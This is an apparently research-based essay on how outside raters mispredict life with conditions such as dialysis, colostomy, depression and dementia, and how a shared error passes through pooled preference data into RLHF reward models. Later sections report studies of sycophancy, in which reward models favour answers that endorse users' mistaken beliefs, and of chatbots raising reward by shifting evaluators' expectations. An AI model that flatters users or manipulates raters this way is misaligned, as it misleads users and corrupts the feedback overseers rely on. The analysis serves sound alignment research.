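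Five of the eight involved walking. The Sheffield group thought moderate trouble with walking would do more damage than moderate trouble with usual activities such as work or housework. Patients' answers implied the reverse for every part of life.

Two other disagreements concerned a person with severe anxiety or depression, moderate pain and moderate trouble with usual activities, who could walk and wash without difficulty. The Sheffield group expected this person to enjoy life more, and to be happier with their relationships, than someone in extreme pain who had severe trouble walking and washing, could not carry on usual activities, and was moderately anxious or depressed. The patient data suggested that the first person would do worse on both. In the remaining disagreement, the group instead overestimated how much severe anxiety or depression would reduce someone's independence.

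Karimi and colleagues call the study a pilot, and it has real limits. Two-thirds of the Sheffield group had degrees, the researchers could not test whether the disagreements were statistically significant, and the estimates for the worst states rely on few people. Only 51 of the 8,022 were unable to do their usual activities, for example. Comparing rankings also can't detect equal pessimism about every state, because people who expected all six to be twice as bad as they are would still rank them correctly.

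Other studies support the finding about depression. Coleman, Greene, Sturm and Evelo (2016) found that people expected others to adapt more readily to depression than to paraplegia, although the evidence suggests the opposite. Rowen, Mulhern and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, cite a study in which patients with depression gave depressed states lower scores than the public did. They also cite research in which people living with various health problems gave more weight to mental health, while members of the public imagining the same problems gave more weight to physical health. None of these studies compared forecasts with a week of measured moods, as the dialysis study did, but their results agree in direction despite their different methods.

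The case that outsiders underestimate the harm of chronic pain is weaker. In arguing for it, Coleman partly relies on a study by Graham, Higuera and Lora (2011), in which people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. That shows that pain is bad for people, but showing that outsiders underestimate the harm would require a comparison with what outsiders expected.

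Some of the evidence points the other way. In Karimi and colleagues' model of the patient data, severe anxiety or depression was associated with happiness about twelve times as strongly as severe pain was. An earlier study by Mukuria and Brazier (2013), which Coleman also cites, found that symptoms of depression and anxiety were far more strongly associated with unhappiness than extreme pain was. On those figures, a rater who thinks pain is as bad as depression would be overrating pain.

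That conclusion would be too hasty, though, because Karimi and colleagues' model compares people in pain with others who are equally anxious or depressed. If years of back pain make a user depressed, the model attributes the resulting unhappiness to depression rather than pain. Outsiders probably underrate pain that lasts for years and wears people down, but none of these studies measured that error directly.

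A rater who underestimates how bad depression is could do as much harm as one who overestimates how bad life with a colostomy is. If a user who has felt empty for months asks whether to see a doctor or wait, the first rater might prefer the answer that recommends waiting. Telling all raters that people adapt better than expected would make that mistake more likely.

### Dementia and what relatives know

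Dementia also reverses the usual pattern. Rowen and colleagues used the time trade-off to compare how 71 people with mild dementia and 78 members of the public scored eight health states. The states described problems such as worrying about forgetting, frustration and loneliness. They also compared 71 carers with 77 other members of the public on eight similar states. They did not tell the public participants that the survey was about dementia.

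Patients scored every state lower than the public did, by 0.21 on average, and carers' scores were lower by 0.18. Over ten years, either gap amounts to about two years of healthy life. For the worst state in the patients' set, the public's average was 0.19 and the patients' was −0.02, so on average patients considered it slightly worse than being dead.

Part of the gap between the patients and the public has little to do with dementia. One of the eight states described someone with no problems, who often felt cheerful and did not worry, and patients still scored it 0.14 lower than the public did. Age may explain some of the difference, since the patients were 78 years old on average and the public 50, and a person of 78 may think differently about trading away years of life. However, adjusting for age and other characteristics barely changed the results. Interviewers doubted that 13% of the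 patients had understood the task, but leaving those patients out made no noticeable difference.

The carers' scores are easier to interpret. They were close to the public's for the problem-free state, but the gap widened as the states got worse, and the carers, who had seen dementia up close, scored the most severe state 0.32 lower than the public did. However, everyone in the study was scoring descriptions. The patients had mild dementia, so they too had to imagine the severe states, and the carers may have had their own exhaustion in mind. The study therefore shows that the public values these states more highly, but not that it overestimates how happy people with dementia are.

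Even people who know a patient well can misjudge what the patient would want. Hospitals often have to ask relatives to decide for patients who cannot speak for themselves. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in various situations, and a relative or other stand-in tried to predict their answers. The stand-ins were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

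Guessing at random between wanting and refusing a treatment would be right half the time, so 68% is modest for people who have often known the patient for decades. A preference rater, who knows a user only from a message or two, probably can't predict that particular person's choices any better. But the figure measures only how well relatives predicted choices, which were mostly hypothetical. A relative can predict a refusal correctly while both of them are wrong about how life after the treatment would feel. The figure also doesn't show whether relatives lean towards too much treatment or too little.

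### Old age

Many young people expect to be less happy when they are old, and on average they seem to be wrong. In *Hope I Die Before I Get Old* (2006), Lacey, Smith and Ubel surveyed more than 500 American adults online, some aged 21 to 40 and the rest over 60. The older group reported being happier, yet both groups thought the average person is happier at 30 than at 70.

The older people made the mistake too. They had been both young and old, and still believed that happiness declines with age, although their own ratings suggested otherwise. Experience of a condition therefore does not guarantee a correct view of it. Dialysis patients similarly overestimated how happy they would be with healthy kidneys.

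The study compared two generations at the same time, and the older one may always have been happier. People over 60 who fill in online surveys are also likely to be healthier than others their age, and very few can have lived in nursing homes. The finding is therefore good evidence about how people picture an ordinary 70-year-old, but poor evidence about a frail 90-year-old. A user who asks whether their mother should move into a care home is more likely to be asking about someone frail and very old.

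Loneliness figures from a much larger survey give some support. The Office for National Statistics found that, among disabled people in England in the year to March 2021, 28.1% of those aged 16 to 24 were lonely often or always, compared with 8.6% of those aged 65 and over. A rater who assumed that older disabled people were lonelier than younger ones would be wrong. But the survey did not ask anyone what they expected, so it does not show whether people make this mistake.

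The table groups the evidence by condition. "Too gloomy" means outsiders expected a worse life, or gave a lower score, than affected people did.

| Condition | Direction of outsiders' error | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | Too gloomy | Forecast mood −0.38, measured mood 0.70, on a scale from −2 to +2 | Fairly strong: direct measures of mood, but 49 pairs and 35% participation |
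| Five chronic illnesses, including diabetes and asthma | Too gloomy | Expected happiness 3.9, reported 5.9, on a scale from 1 to 9 | Moderate: one study that pools the illnesses |
| Spinal cord injury | Too gloomy | 17% of trauma staff expected an average or better quality of life; 86% of survivors reported one | Moderate: a very large gap, but the two groups answered in separate studies |
| Disability in general | Right that the average is lower; often too gloomy about individuals, probably | Life satisfaction 6.5 for disabled people and 7.6 for others, out of 10 | Strong for the averages, weak for the size of any error |
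| Physical illness, scored by patients and the public | None, or slightly too gloomy | 0 to 0.05 on the health scale; 0.24 when patients scored their own health | Mixed: two meta-analyses disagree, and the 0.24 rests on three studies |
| Depression and severe anxiety | Probably not gloomy enough | Rankings only, so no reliable figure | Moderate on direction: several methods agree, but the most detailed study is a small pilot |
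| Chronic pain | Possibly not gloomy enough | Unknown | Weak: no direct comparison of forecasts with experience |
| Dementia | Probably not gloomy enough | Public scores higher than patients' by 0.21 and carers' by 0.18 | Moderate for the scores, weak for feelings |
| Old age | Too gloomy | Both age groups expected a decline in happiness; the older group was happier | Moderate for healthy people around 70, weak for frail people |
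| Patients' treatment wishes, as predicted by relatives | Unclear | Right 68% of the time | Fairly strong on accuracy: 16 studies, mostly of hypothetical choices |

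## Whether affected people's own reports are the right standard

When healthy people expect dialysis patients to have a bleak mood and patients report an ordinary one, the gap alone doesn't show who is wrong. Outsiders may be mispredicting how the life feels. Patients may be describing it too favourably, because they have come to use the rating scale differently or are fooling themselves. Or both groups may agree about how the days feel but value different things. Different values can explain a gap in verdicts on a whole life, or in the number of years people would give up to change it, but not a gap in mood scores.

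Only misprediction would be a factual mistake by a rater, so it matters how much of the gap it explains. In the invented colostomy example, the rater predicted 4.6 out of 10, and the person's average was 6.4. Suppose the person reports that 6.4 but has become more generous with numbers since the operation, and would once have called the same life a 5.9. Then:

reported − forecast = (reported − felt) + (felt − forecast)

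6.4 − 4.6 = (6.4 − 5.9) + (5.9 − 4.6)

1.8 = 0.5 + 1.3

The rater is still too pessimistic, but by 1.3 points rather than 1.8. If the person had become 1.8 points more generous in scoring their own life, the rater would have been right.

### Whether a score still means the same thing

Psychologists call a change in what someone means by a given score *scale recalibration*. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the idea with an older experiment on income. Participants estimated that the women they were shown earned less than the men, yet described the women as more financially successful, apparently because they held women to a lower standard. Similarly, someone with lung disease might call their health "good" and mean good for a person with lung disease.

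Older people seem to rate their health relative to others their age. Ubel and colleagues (2005) varied the definition of the top of the scale. The average rating was about 73 out of 100 whether the top was "perfect health" or perfect health for someone of the respondent's age (73.1 and 72.9), but it was 65.0 when the top was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When no age was specified, respondents had apparently compared themselves with their own age group. The eight-point difference is sizeable, but it concerns health, and people may not rate their happiness the same way.

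Lacey and colleagues looked for recalibration in judgments of quality of life. They recruited 265 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a group of lung diseases that includes emphysema), 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Each person rated 25 conditions from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (an ideal quality of life). The conditions ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down and included problems unrelated to health. A colostomy averaged 37.6, below a bad marriage (42.8) and unemployment with few prospects (43.1).

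Both groups of patients ranked their own disease higher than people without it did, and they showed no sign of using the scale differently overall. If they had merely used higher numbers, they should have scored everything higher, and their own disease should have kept its place in the order. The difference in scores was clear for diabetes and only just statistically significant for lung disease.

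That rules out a general inflation of scores, but patients who are lenient only about their own illness would also move it up the ranking. The design gives some protection against this because participants saw all 25 conditions listed in the order their scores implied and could change them, so anyone who had placed diabetes in an odd position had a chance to notice.

Patients' answers can also depend on what they think a survey is about. Ubel and colleagues describe a survey of people with Parkinson's disease in which researchers varied the introduction. Patients' satisfaction with life was more closely tied to their health when the researchers introduced the survey as a study of Parkinson's than when they introduced it as a general survey. The Parkinson's introduction presumably made patients think about the disease, so they too can be subject to the focusing illusion, which might make their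 reports gloomier.

Pain ratings are evidence against the idea that ill people generally overrate their lives. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that pain patients gave pain lower scores than other people did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign for an outsider to react to. The dementia and depression findings also fit this pattern. Some patients may still recalibrate, but discounting all ill people's reports would make the errors about pain and depression worse.

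### What colostomy patients would give up

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had received a colostomy. Surgeons had since reversed the colostomy for 100 of these patients, restoring normal bowel function. Current patients, former patients and the public all answered a time trade-off question about life with a colostomy. In the patients' version, respondents imagined having 120 months left to live and said how many of those months they would give up to spend the rest without a colostomy.

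According to Ubel and colleagues, current patients would give up 12 months, and former patients more than three times as many. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) appears to describe the same project but gives a median of 18 months for current patients. On the scale from 0 to 1, these figures put current patients' score at 0.90 or 0.85 and former patients' score below 0.70. The former patients' answers resembled those of the public.

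Former patients have lived with a colostomy, and they agree with people who never have. This is hard to explain if the public is simply ignorant. The philosopher Eyal (2020), in *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients*, argues similarly for trusting people who have recovered. According to Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, Eyal asks why people who come off dialysis after many years judge it to be so bad if life on dialysis is so good. Current patients may have forgotten what health was like.

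Eyal therefore proposes lowering current patients' scores by multiplying them by the ratio of former patients' scores to current patients' scores. If current patients score a condition at 0.90 and former patients score it at 0.70, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.78. If current patients score a similar condition at 0.80, the adjusted score would be about 0.62.

The same result can also be evidence against the former patients' reports. Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients were applying a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them rather than remembering life with one. That would explain why their answers resembled those of people who had never had a colostomy.

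Research on other illnesses gives this suspicion mixed support. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women recalled their earlier condition as significantly worse than they had reported at the time on seven of ten measures. They had scored their ability to carry on with work and other activities at 72 out of 100, but later remembered it as 41. Their memory of overall quality of life, which is closer to what a time trade-off measures, did not differ significantly from their original reports. *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* found more accurate recall among hip and knee patients, who remembered their health before surgery as only slightly worse than they had reported, a difference that could have been due to chance.

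Menzel adds that people who chose an operation have a motive to believe it was worthwhile, which could lead them to underrate their life before it. Menzel also objects to extending Eyal's correction to incurable conditions. Everyone who lives with such a condition for long adapts to it and no one recovers, so lowering their scores to match those of recovered patients would misdescribe the only lives being assessed.

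Alternatively, both groups may have been right about their own experience. Lacey and colleagues mention earlier work by members of their team suggesting that the prospect of getting better can hold back adaptation. Someone who expects to be rid of the bag soon has less reason to reorganise their life around it. Former patients may therefore really have been less happy with their colostomies than people who expected to keep theirs. In that case, the user in the example, whose colostomy would be permanent, has more to learn from people with permanent ones.

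Even the current patients would have given up at least a tenth of their remaining life to be rid of the bag, although Loewenstein and Ubel say that people with colostomies report nearly normal moods.

### Following people from before the disability

Most of the evidence so far compares one group of people with another. Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, can compare a person's well-being before and after they become disabled. These studies have generally found a large fall in well-being followed by, at best, an incomplete recovery.

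The psychologist Richard Lucas used two surveys, one German and one British, and found that people's life satisfaction dropped substantially after they became disabled and mostly stayed down. By contrast, people adapted to marriage within a couple of years on average. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* quotes Lucas's conclusion that "adaptation is not inevitable".

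*Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) found more recovery in the same British survey. It counted people as disabled if they were too ill or impaired to work. Among 61 people with at least five consecutive years of data, life satisfaction averaged about 4.8 out of 7 before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later, a recovery of roughly a third of the loss.

Their main estimates use many more people and adjust for things like income and age. For people who could still manage everyday tasks such as housework and climbing stairs, the immediate loss was 0.407 points. After three years of disability, the loss was:

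0.407 + 0.055 − 0.266 = 0.196

That is a recovery of about 52%. For people who could not manage at least one of those tasks, the loss fell from 0.600 to 0.406, a recovery of about 32%.

These figures depend heavily on the statistical method. They come from a *fixed-effects* model, which looks only at how each person changes over time. A *random-effects* model, which also compares different people with each other, showed no recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee think this explains most of their disagreement with Lucas, whose method was closer to random effects, but they could not fully resolve it. The fixed-effects figures seem more relevant to adaptation, because people who become disabled tend to be less satisfied beforehand. The 61 people started at 4.8, when the average for people without a disability was 5.28, and comparing different people can make that earlier lower satisfaction look like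 an effect of the disability. The recovery estimate also changed with the sample. Among people who stayed in the survey throughout, it rose to more than 60% for severe disability, and for moderate disability the data were consistent with a full recovery.

A further problem is that people's well-being had already fallen up to two years before they counted as disabled, as Jennifer Gilbert points out in *Adaptation to disability*. Some were presumably becoming ill. If so, the "before" score is too low, and the full loss is larger than it looks. If they were losing jobs or marriages instead, part of the later unhappiness has little to do with the disability.

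Later studies mostly agree that recovery is partial and depends on the kind of disability. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) followed more than 9,000 people in the UK and found that life satisfaction and self-rated health both fell substantially at the onset of disability, then partly recovered, with life satisfaction recovering more. *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Köhler and Vanhoutte, 2024) studied more than 3,500 older Europeans and found that well-being returned to its earlier level after a short-lived disability but recovered much less when the disability persisted.

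*What Happens to People After Moderate and Serious Disability?* (Powdthavee, 2008) examines satisfaction with areas of life such as health, income and social life. Moderately disabled people adapted completely in all of them, while severely disabled people hardly adapted at all. The most optimistic result is from *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011), where German men of working age eventually returned to the life satisfaction they had before becoming disabled.

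Recalibration could make any of these recoveries look bigger than they were, because a panel study treats a person's 5 this year as equal to their 5 several years ago. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* tried to avoid this problem by using plots of how people's life satisfaction had changed over ten years. Of the 1,127 people whose plots showed enough movement, only 147, or 13%, had roughly returned to their starting level. But such plots rely on memory, and the colostomy survey shows how doubtful memory can be.

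Oswald and Powdthavee reply that if disabled people had simply redefined the scale, their scores should not have stayed low for years. This is evidence against a complete redefinition, but not against a partial one that hides some of the loss. Their better evidence is that a separate questionnaire about psychological distress also showed a recovery.

A severe disability can permanently lower someone's life satisfaction and still do much less damage than a healthy person expects, so these findings don't show that outsiders' forecasts are accurate. None of these panel studies asked outsiders for a forecast, so they can't measure the misprediction directly. They do show that a rater would also be wrong to expect everyone to return to their earlier level of life satisfaction.

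Newly disabled people may make that mistake about themselves. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, patients with spinal cord injuries expected their health to improve by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the first and third interviews, but they reported an improvement of 0.06. Someone injured a month ago can speak with authority about life since the injury, but not necessarily about what it will be like in the third year.

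### Whether contentment is enough

Suppose someone with a severe disability reports being happy, uses the scale as everyone else does and remembers everything accurately. Some philosophers would still not accept the report as proof that the person's life is going well. They worry about *adaptive preferences*, which people form by learning to want only what they can get.

The standard example is the *happy slave*. A slave might be cheerful, and might even prefer slavery to freedom, but slavery would still damage the slave's real interests. The health version comes from Wolff and colleagues (2012), according to *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review by Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) of the arguments over who should value states of health. On Wolff and colleagues' view, choice, freedom and opportunity matter even when losing them doesn't make a person less happy.

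Some forms of adaptation are no cause for worry because they really do improve people's lives. Menzel and colleagues (2002), whose list the review draws on, give the example of a cyclist who becomes paraplegic and takes up aerobic exercise in a wheelchair. Other people get better at using the abilities they still have. Adaptation is more worrying when people give up on things they could still achieve, or can't bring themselves to admit how limited they are. But all of these people might report 7 out of 10, so we can't tell from the score which kind of adaptation produced it.

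The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), objects to using the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss what disabled people say about their lives. We call a contented slave's preferences adaptive because we already have good reason to think that slavery is bad. To say the same of a disabled person's contentment, we would need an independent reason to think that disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. Without that requirement, a majority could explain away the testimony of any minority whose life it considered inferior, as people have done with gay people's contentment.

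Barnes argues that physical disability is, in itself, a way of being different rather than worse off. This can be true even if a disability makes some good things unavailable, as many other features of a person do, and even if disabled people are worse off because others treat them badly.

This seems a good reply to someone who discounts disabled people's testimony merely because they have adapted, but it is less decisive when people describe a loss themselves. The colostomy patients said they would give up a year or more of life to be rid of the bag, so we can conclude that the bag is a burden to them without overruling what they say. A person born deaf who wouldn't accept a cure has given no such sign of a loss.

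The *capabilities* approach, associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, provides an independent reason of the kind Barnes asks for. On this approach, how well a life goes depends partly on what the person is able to do and be, whether or not they use those abilities. Someone who can no longer climb stairs has lost the option of visiting a friend on the third floor, even if they never think about it. An outsider might notice that loss when the person no longer does. But a lift would restore the option without changing the person's body, so the building can be as responsible for a missing capability as the impairment is.

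Loewenstein and Ubel reach a similar view from economics. If governments cared only about mood, they would have to treat a rise in paraplegia as almost harmless, because people with paraplegia report moods fairly close to everyone else's. Yet people with and without such conditions agree that it is better to be healthy. Loewenstein and Ubel think mood leaves out meaning and capabilities, which people care about even when they have little effect on happiness. But they don't want to rely on choices alone either, since people often base their choices on bad forecasts. They conclude that no single measure is enough and that the right mix depends on the case.

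### Patients or the public

Health economists have argued for decades about whether to use patients' scores or the public's. Helgesson and colleagues found 82 articles that gave reasons for one or the other. The most common argument for asking patients is that they know what the condition is like. A written description always leaves things out, and the public tends to focus on what the illness takes away. Kahneman (2008) went further and said that researchers who ask sighted people to trade years of life against blindness are measuring fear.

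Much of the case for asking the public, including the argument that the public pays for healthcare, is not about accuracy. Helgesson and colleagues reply that such arguments concern who should have a say over spending, not how good or bad a condition is. The payment argument also has no obvious counterpart in preference rating, because the rater isn't paying for the user's operation.

Patients often give their own condition a higher score than the public does, which makes a treatment that improves it look less valuable. This is evidence against another common worry, that patients will exaggerate to get more funding for their illness.

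A better argument for relying on the public is that patients may no longer remember full health well enough to compare it with their own. But healthy people have the same difficulty judging states of health far from theirs. Being paralysed on one side may seem to them about as bad as being paralysed on one side and unable to speak, while the difference is enormous to someone who is paralysed but can still talk. *It must be awful for them* suggests that such gaps may arise because people judge from different states of health, without either group simply overrating or underrating the condition.

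Helgesson and colleagues judged that experience is probably the most accurate source, mainly because people living with a condition know more about it. They call this conclusion tentative and disclose that one of them had previously published experience-based scores, derived from members of the public valuing their own current health. They also think the answer depends on what a state of health is. If it consists entirely of what being in it is like, there is no outside standard by which the patient could be wrong. If it includes lost opportunities, outsiders may sometimes see something the patient has stopped noticing.

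### What self-reports can settle

Affected people's reports are the best available evidence of how a condition feels to live with, especially when researchers ask about current feelings rather than remembered ones. The reports can also show whether people's well-being recovers, if researchers started collecting them before the condition began.

Affected people's reports can't establish how much a longer life is worth compared with an intact body. Patients' trade-offs are useful because they show what people in that position would give up, but the user may care more about swimming, or about living to see a grandchild grow up. Surveys also can't establish whether a lost ability matters to someone who doesn't miss it.

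In the colostomy example, answer B warned that a permanent bag is "a heavy loss". If that means the user will be miserable for years, the evidence from people with colostomies is against it. But most current patients would probably agree with the warning if it means the user will lose something they would give up a lot to get back.

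## How a shared misprediction enters a reward model

Suppose outside raters each underestimate the quality of life with a colostomy by roughly the same amount. Engineers pool thousands of their choices to fit a reward model, so it matters whether pooling removes the error or preserves it. The standard formula for fitting the model is simple enough to work through by hand.

### From forecasts to scores

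Reward models commonly rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which treats each pick as a noisy comparison between two values. If a rater thinks that following answer A would be worth *u*(A) to the user and following answer B would be worth *u*(B), the chance that the rater picks A is:

P(A) = σ(*k* × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)]), where σ(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*t*))

The *logistic function*, σ, turns any number into a probability. When the two answers seem equally good, the difference is zero and each has a 50% chance of being picked. The factor *k* sets how reliably raters pick the answer they think is better, from choosing at random when *k* = 0 to almost always picking that answer when *k* is very high.

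To fit a reward model, engineers adjust the two answers' scores until the formula's percentage matches how often raters picked A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the percentage.

Now suppose that following A leaves the user with a colostomy, following B does not, and outside raters undervalue life with a colostomy by an amount *e*. Their chance of picking A becomes:

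P(A) = σ(*k* × [*u*(A) − *e* − *u*(B)])

In an invented example, answer A persuades the user to accept the colostomy and answer B persuades them to refuse it. On a scale from 0 to 1, accepting is really worth 0.80 to this user. Refusing is worth 0.70, because it makes the cancer more likely to return. Outsiders undervalue life with a colostomy by 0.25, so they think accepting is worth only 0.55. The factor *k* is 5.

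Affected raters: σ(5 × [0.80 − 0.70]) = σ(0.50) = 62.2%

Outside raters: σ(5 × [0.55 − 0.70]) = σ(−0.75) = 32.1%

If 5% of the raters have lived with a colostomy, the pooled figure is:

0.05 × 62.2% + 0.95 × 32.1% = 33.6%

The better answer gets about 34% of the picks. A reward model that reproduces this figure scores A 0.68 points below B, but one fitted only to affected raters would score A 0.50 points above B.

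Affected people would have to make up about 59% of the raters for most picks to go to A. The share is that high because the average error across the whole pool has to fall to about 0.10, the true difference between the answers. With 60% affected raters, the average error is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the curve of the logistic function lowers the required share to about 59%. The required share changes little with *k*, from 60% when *k* is 1 to 54% when *k* is 20.

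The size of the misprediction matters much more:

| Outsiders undervalue the colostomy by | Outside raters who pick A | All raters who pick A, if 5% are affected | Share of affected raters needed for a majority to pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | None |
| 0.05 | 56% | 57% | None |
| 0.15 | 44% | 45% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 34% | 59% |

An error of 0.25 is near the largest found in studies of health scores. If the error for colostomies is closer to 0.05, the average gap in Peeters's time trade-off studies, most outsiders would still pick the better answer. But forecasts of how the user will *feel* may be further off, as they were for dialysis.

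A shared error also has to exceed the true difference between the answers to reverse the majority. If refusing the colostomy were worth only 0.40, 68% of outsiders would pick A despite undervaluing it by 0.25. Reversals therefore happen in close decisions, which are probably the ones people most want advice about.

The pooled figure, like a single pick, does not show why A lost. Raters would produce the same 34% if they all knew exactly what a colostomy was like and considered accepting it worth 0.14 less than refusing it.

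The same arithmetic applies with the sign reversed when outsiders *overvalue* life with a condition, as they may with depression.

### Why more raters don't help

Pooling protects against errors that differ from rater to rater. If half the outsiders undervalue the colostomy by 0.25 and half overvalue it by 0.25, the first group picks A 32% of the time and the second 85%, for an average of 59%. That is slightly below the correct 62%, but A is still chosen more often than not. Errors of this kind move the average towards 50% but not past it.

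When the raters all err in the same direction, adding more raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. The share who pick A would usually fall between 24% and 43% with 100 raters, and between 33% and 35% with 10,000. A majority of a three-rater panel would choose A about 26% of the time, by luck, and a majority of a 101-rater panel would almost never choose it.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* does similar arithmetic for another influence raters might share, the strain of long hours on disturbing material. If a fraction *f* of picks come from strained raters, and strain changes their chance of picking an answer by δ, the pooled figure moves by *f* × δ, however many raters there are. Applying the same formula to the colostomy example, with *f* at 0.95 and δ at about −30 percentage points, gives the same fall from 62% to 34%.

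The paper separates this shift from the problem of raters who resemble one another. People who work for the same vendor under the same conditions may give similar answers, so 1,000 of them supply fewer than 1,000 independent opinions. If they work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the effective number is:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

This makes the pooled figure less precise but does not bias it. The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real value among RLHF raters.

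Simulated raters can make a training method look safer than it is. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives its simulated raters a higher chance of error when two answers have similar scores. This is more realistic than scattering mistakes at random, but at every noise setting the better answer has at least an even chance of winning, so the simulation can't reproduce the colostomy example, where most raters prefer the worse answer. A method that works well under such noise might therefore still fail when raters share a false belief.

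### When the error cancels

A user who already has a colostomy might ask how to stop the bag from leaking at night. Outside raters may think this person's life is worse than it is, but both answers leave the user with a colostomy, so the error drops out:

[*u*(A) − *e*] − [*u*(B) − *e*] = *u*(A) − *u*(B)

On this model, outsiders would pick the better answer as often as affected raters would if both answers led to the same condition. The misprediction matters only when the answers lead to different conditions, as they might when someone asks whether to start dialysis or move into a care home.

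In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a related result about *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Only *mixed pairs*, in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it, can make a reward model favour endorsement. Comparing two endorsing answers cannot, however biased the raters are.

They also show that the tilt depends on the average strength of preference across the mixed pairs, measured in log-odds, rather than on the number of pairs raters get wrong. If the result carries over, a few pairs in which raters strongly favoured accepting a colostomy could outweigh many in which they mildly favoured refusing it.

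The errors cancel only if *e* is the same on both sides, and it may not be. Suppose the user with a colostomy asks whether to take a job that requires a lot of travel. Neither answer changes the colostomy, but a rater who imagines that the bag makes travelling miserable will undervalue life with the new job more than life without it.

The error can also affect the rating when the two answers differ only in how they describe the condition. A rater who expects people with the condition to be miserable may think the more hopeful description is false and rate it lower, even if the user would do the same thing after reading either answer.

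### How training can enlarge the error

The reward model's scores reach users only after engineers train a chatbot to earn high ones. They usually also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has strength λ and training works perfectly, the result is:

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^([score of A − score of B] ÷ λ)

Here the odds of A are the number of times the chatbot gives answer A for each time it gives answer B. Suppose it starts out giving the two equally often. With the scores from the mostly outside raters and λ = 1, it ends up giving A 34% of the time, as often as the raters pick it. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.2, it gives A 3% of the time. If the scores had come from affected raters alone, it would have given A 62% of the time at λ = 1 and 92% at λ = 0.2. The chatbot can therefore give the same answer almost every time under a weak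 penalty, even when raters split two to one.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, which real training lacks. Their formulas also imply that the effect is very small when the chatbot almost always gave the same kind of answer before training. If it hardly ever advised refusing a colostomy, a modest bias in the scores would change its advice little.

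Their experiment tested whether the reward model's tilt toward agreeing with the user predicts the chatbot's behaviour. They used factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

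The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses to each question and kept only the one with the highest score. Generating more responses increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias toward agreement carries over to the chatbot's responses. It does not establish where the bias came from, because the experiment began with trained reward models rather than with their raters.

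A reward model may also exaggerate raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgments and found that the models favored vague answers and jargon more than people did. Nobody appears to have checked whether the same happens with gloomy answers about illness.

### Forecasts that the chatbot can change

The error *e* in the worked case exists before the rater reads either answer. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the chatbot created the false expectation itself. Their theory covers both situations with one definition, the *foresight value*, which is how good the evaluator expects the outcome to be:

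foresight value = the average of EU(*s*, *z*; θ), with each state *s* weighted by *b*(*s* | *z*)

Here *z* is the evaluator's state of mind after the conversation, *s* is a possible state of the world, and *b*(*s* | *z*) is how likely the evaluator thinks that state is. EU is the expected utility that follows, summed over a period, with later events counting for less. θ represents the user's own preferences, so the definition separates what the user wants from what the evaluator believes will happen.

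In the colostomy example, *s* might include how well people with colostomies adapt. A rater who gives too little weight to the states in which they adapt well will get a foresight value that is too low, even if the rater understands perfectly what the user wants.

Liang and colleagues are mainly concerned that *b* depends on *z*, which the chatbot's answer affects. The chatbot can then raise its reward by changing what raters believe, and it may get better at this during training. A fixed error about a group doesn't depend on the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot can earn reward by agreeing with the error but not by changing it.

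The errors probably also differ in direction. Training a chatbot for approval rewards it for making evaluators too optimistic, whereas most outsiders seem to be too pessimistic about physical illness before the chatbot writes anything.

The distinction also limits the protection the theory offers. Liang and colleagues propose replacing the evaluator's forecast with a simulated outcome. They argue that the simulator can be inaccurate as long as its errors do not depend on the chatbot's answer, because the chatbot then gains nothing by distorting the evaluator's expectations. A simulator that always portrayed people with colostomies as miserable would meet that condition and still pass on the error.

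Most mispredictions can change at least a little, though. Answer A in the original example mentions that many people with a colostomy return to work, sport and travel. A rater who believes this will predict a better life for someone with a colostomy, so the answer may reduce the error that lowers its own rating.

### Comparing raters inside and outside a group

No annotation study seems to have measured *e*, the error in raters' forecasts of other people's well-being. Researchers have instead compared how people inside and outside a group judge comments about that group. Most of these studies measure offence or harm, so they can show whether raters with similar backgrounds tend to judge alike, but not whether those raters misjudge how someone's life will go.

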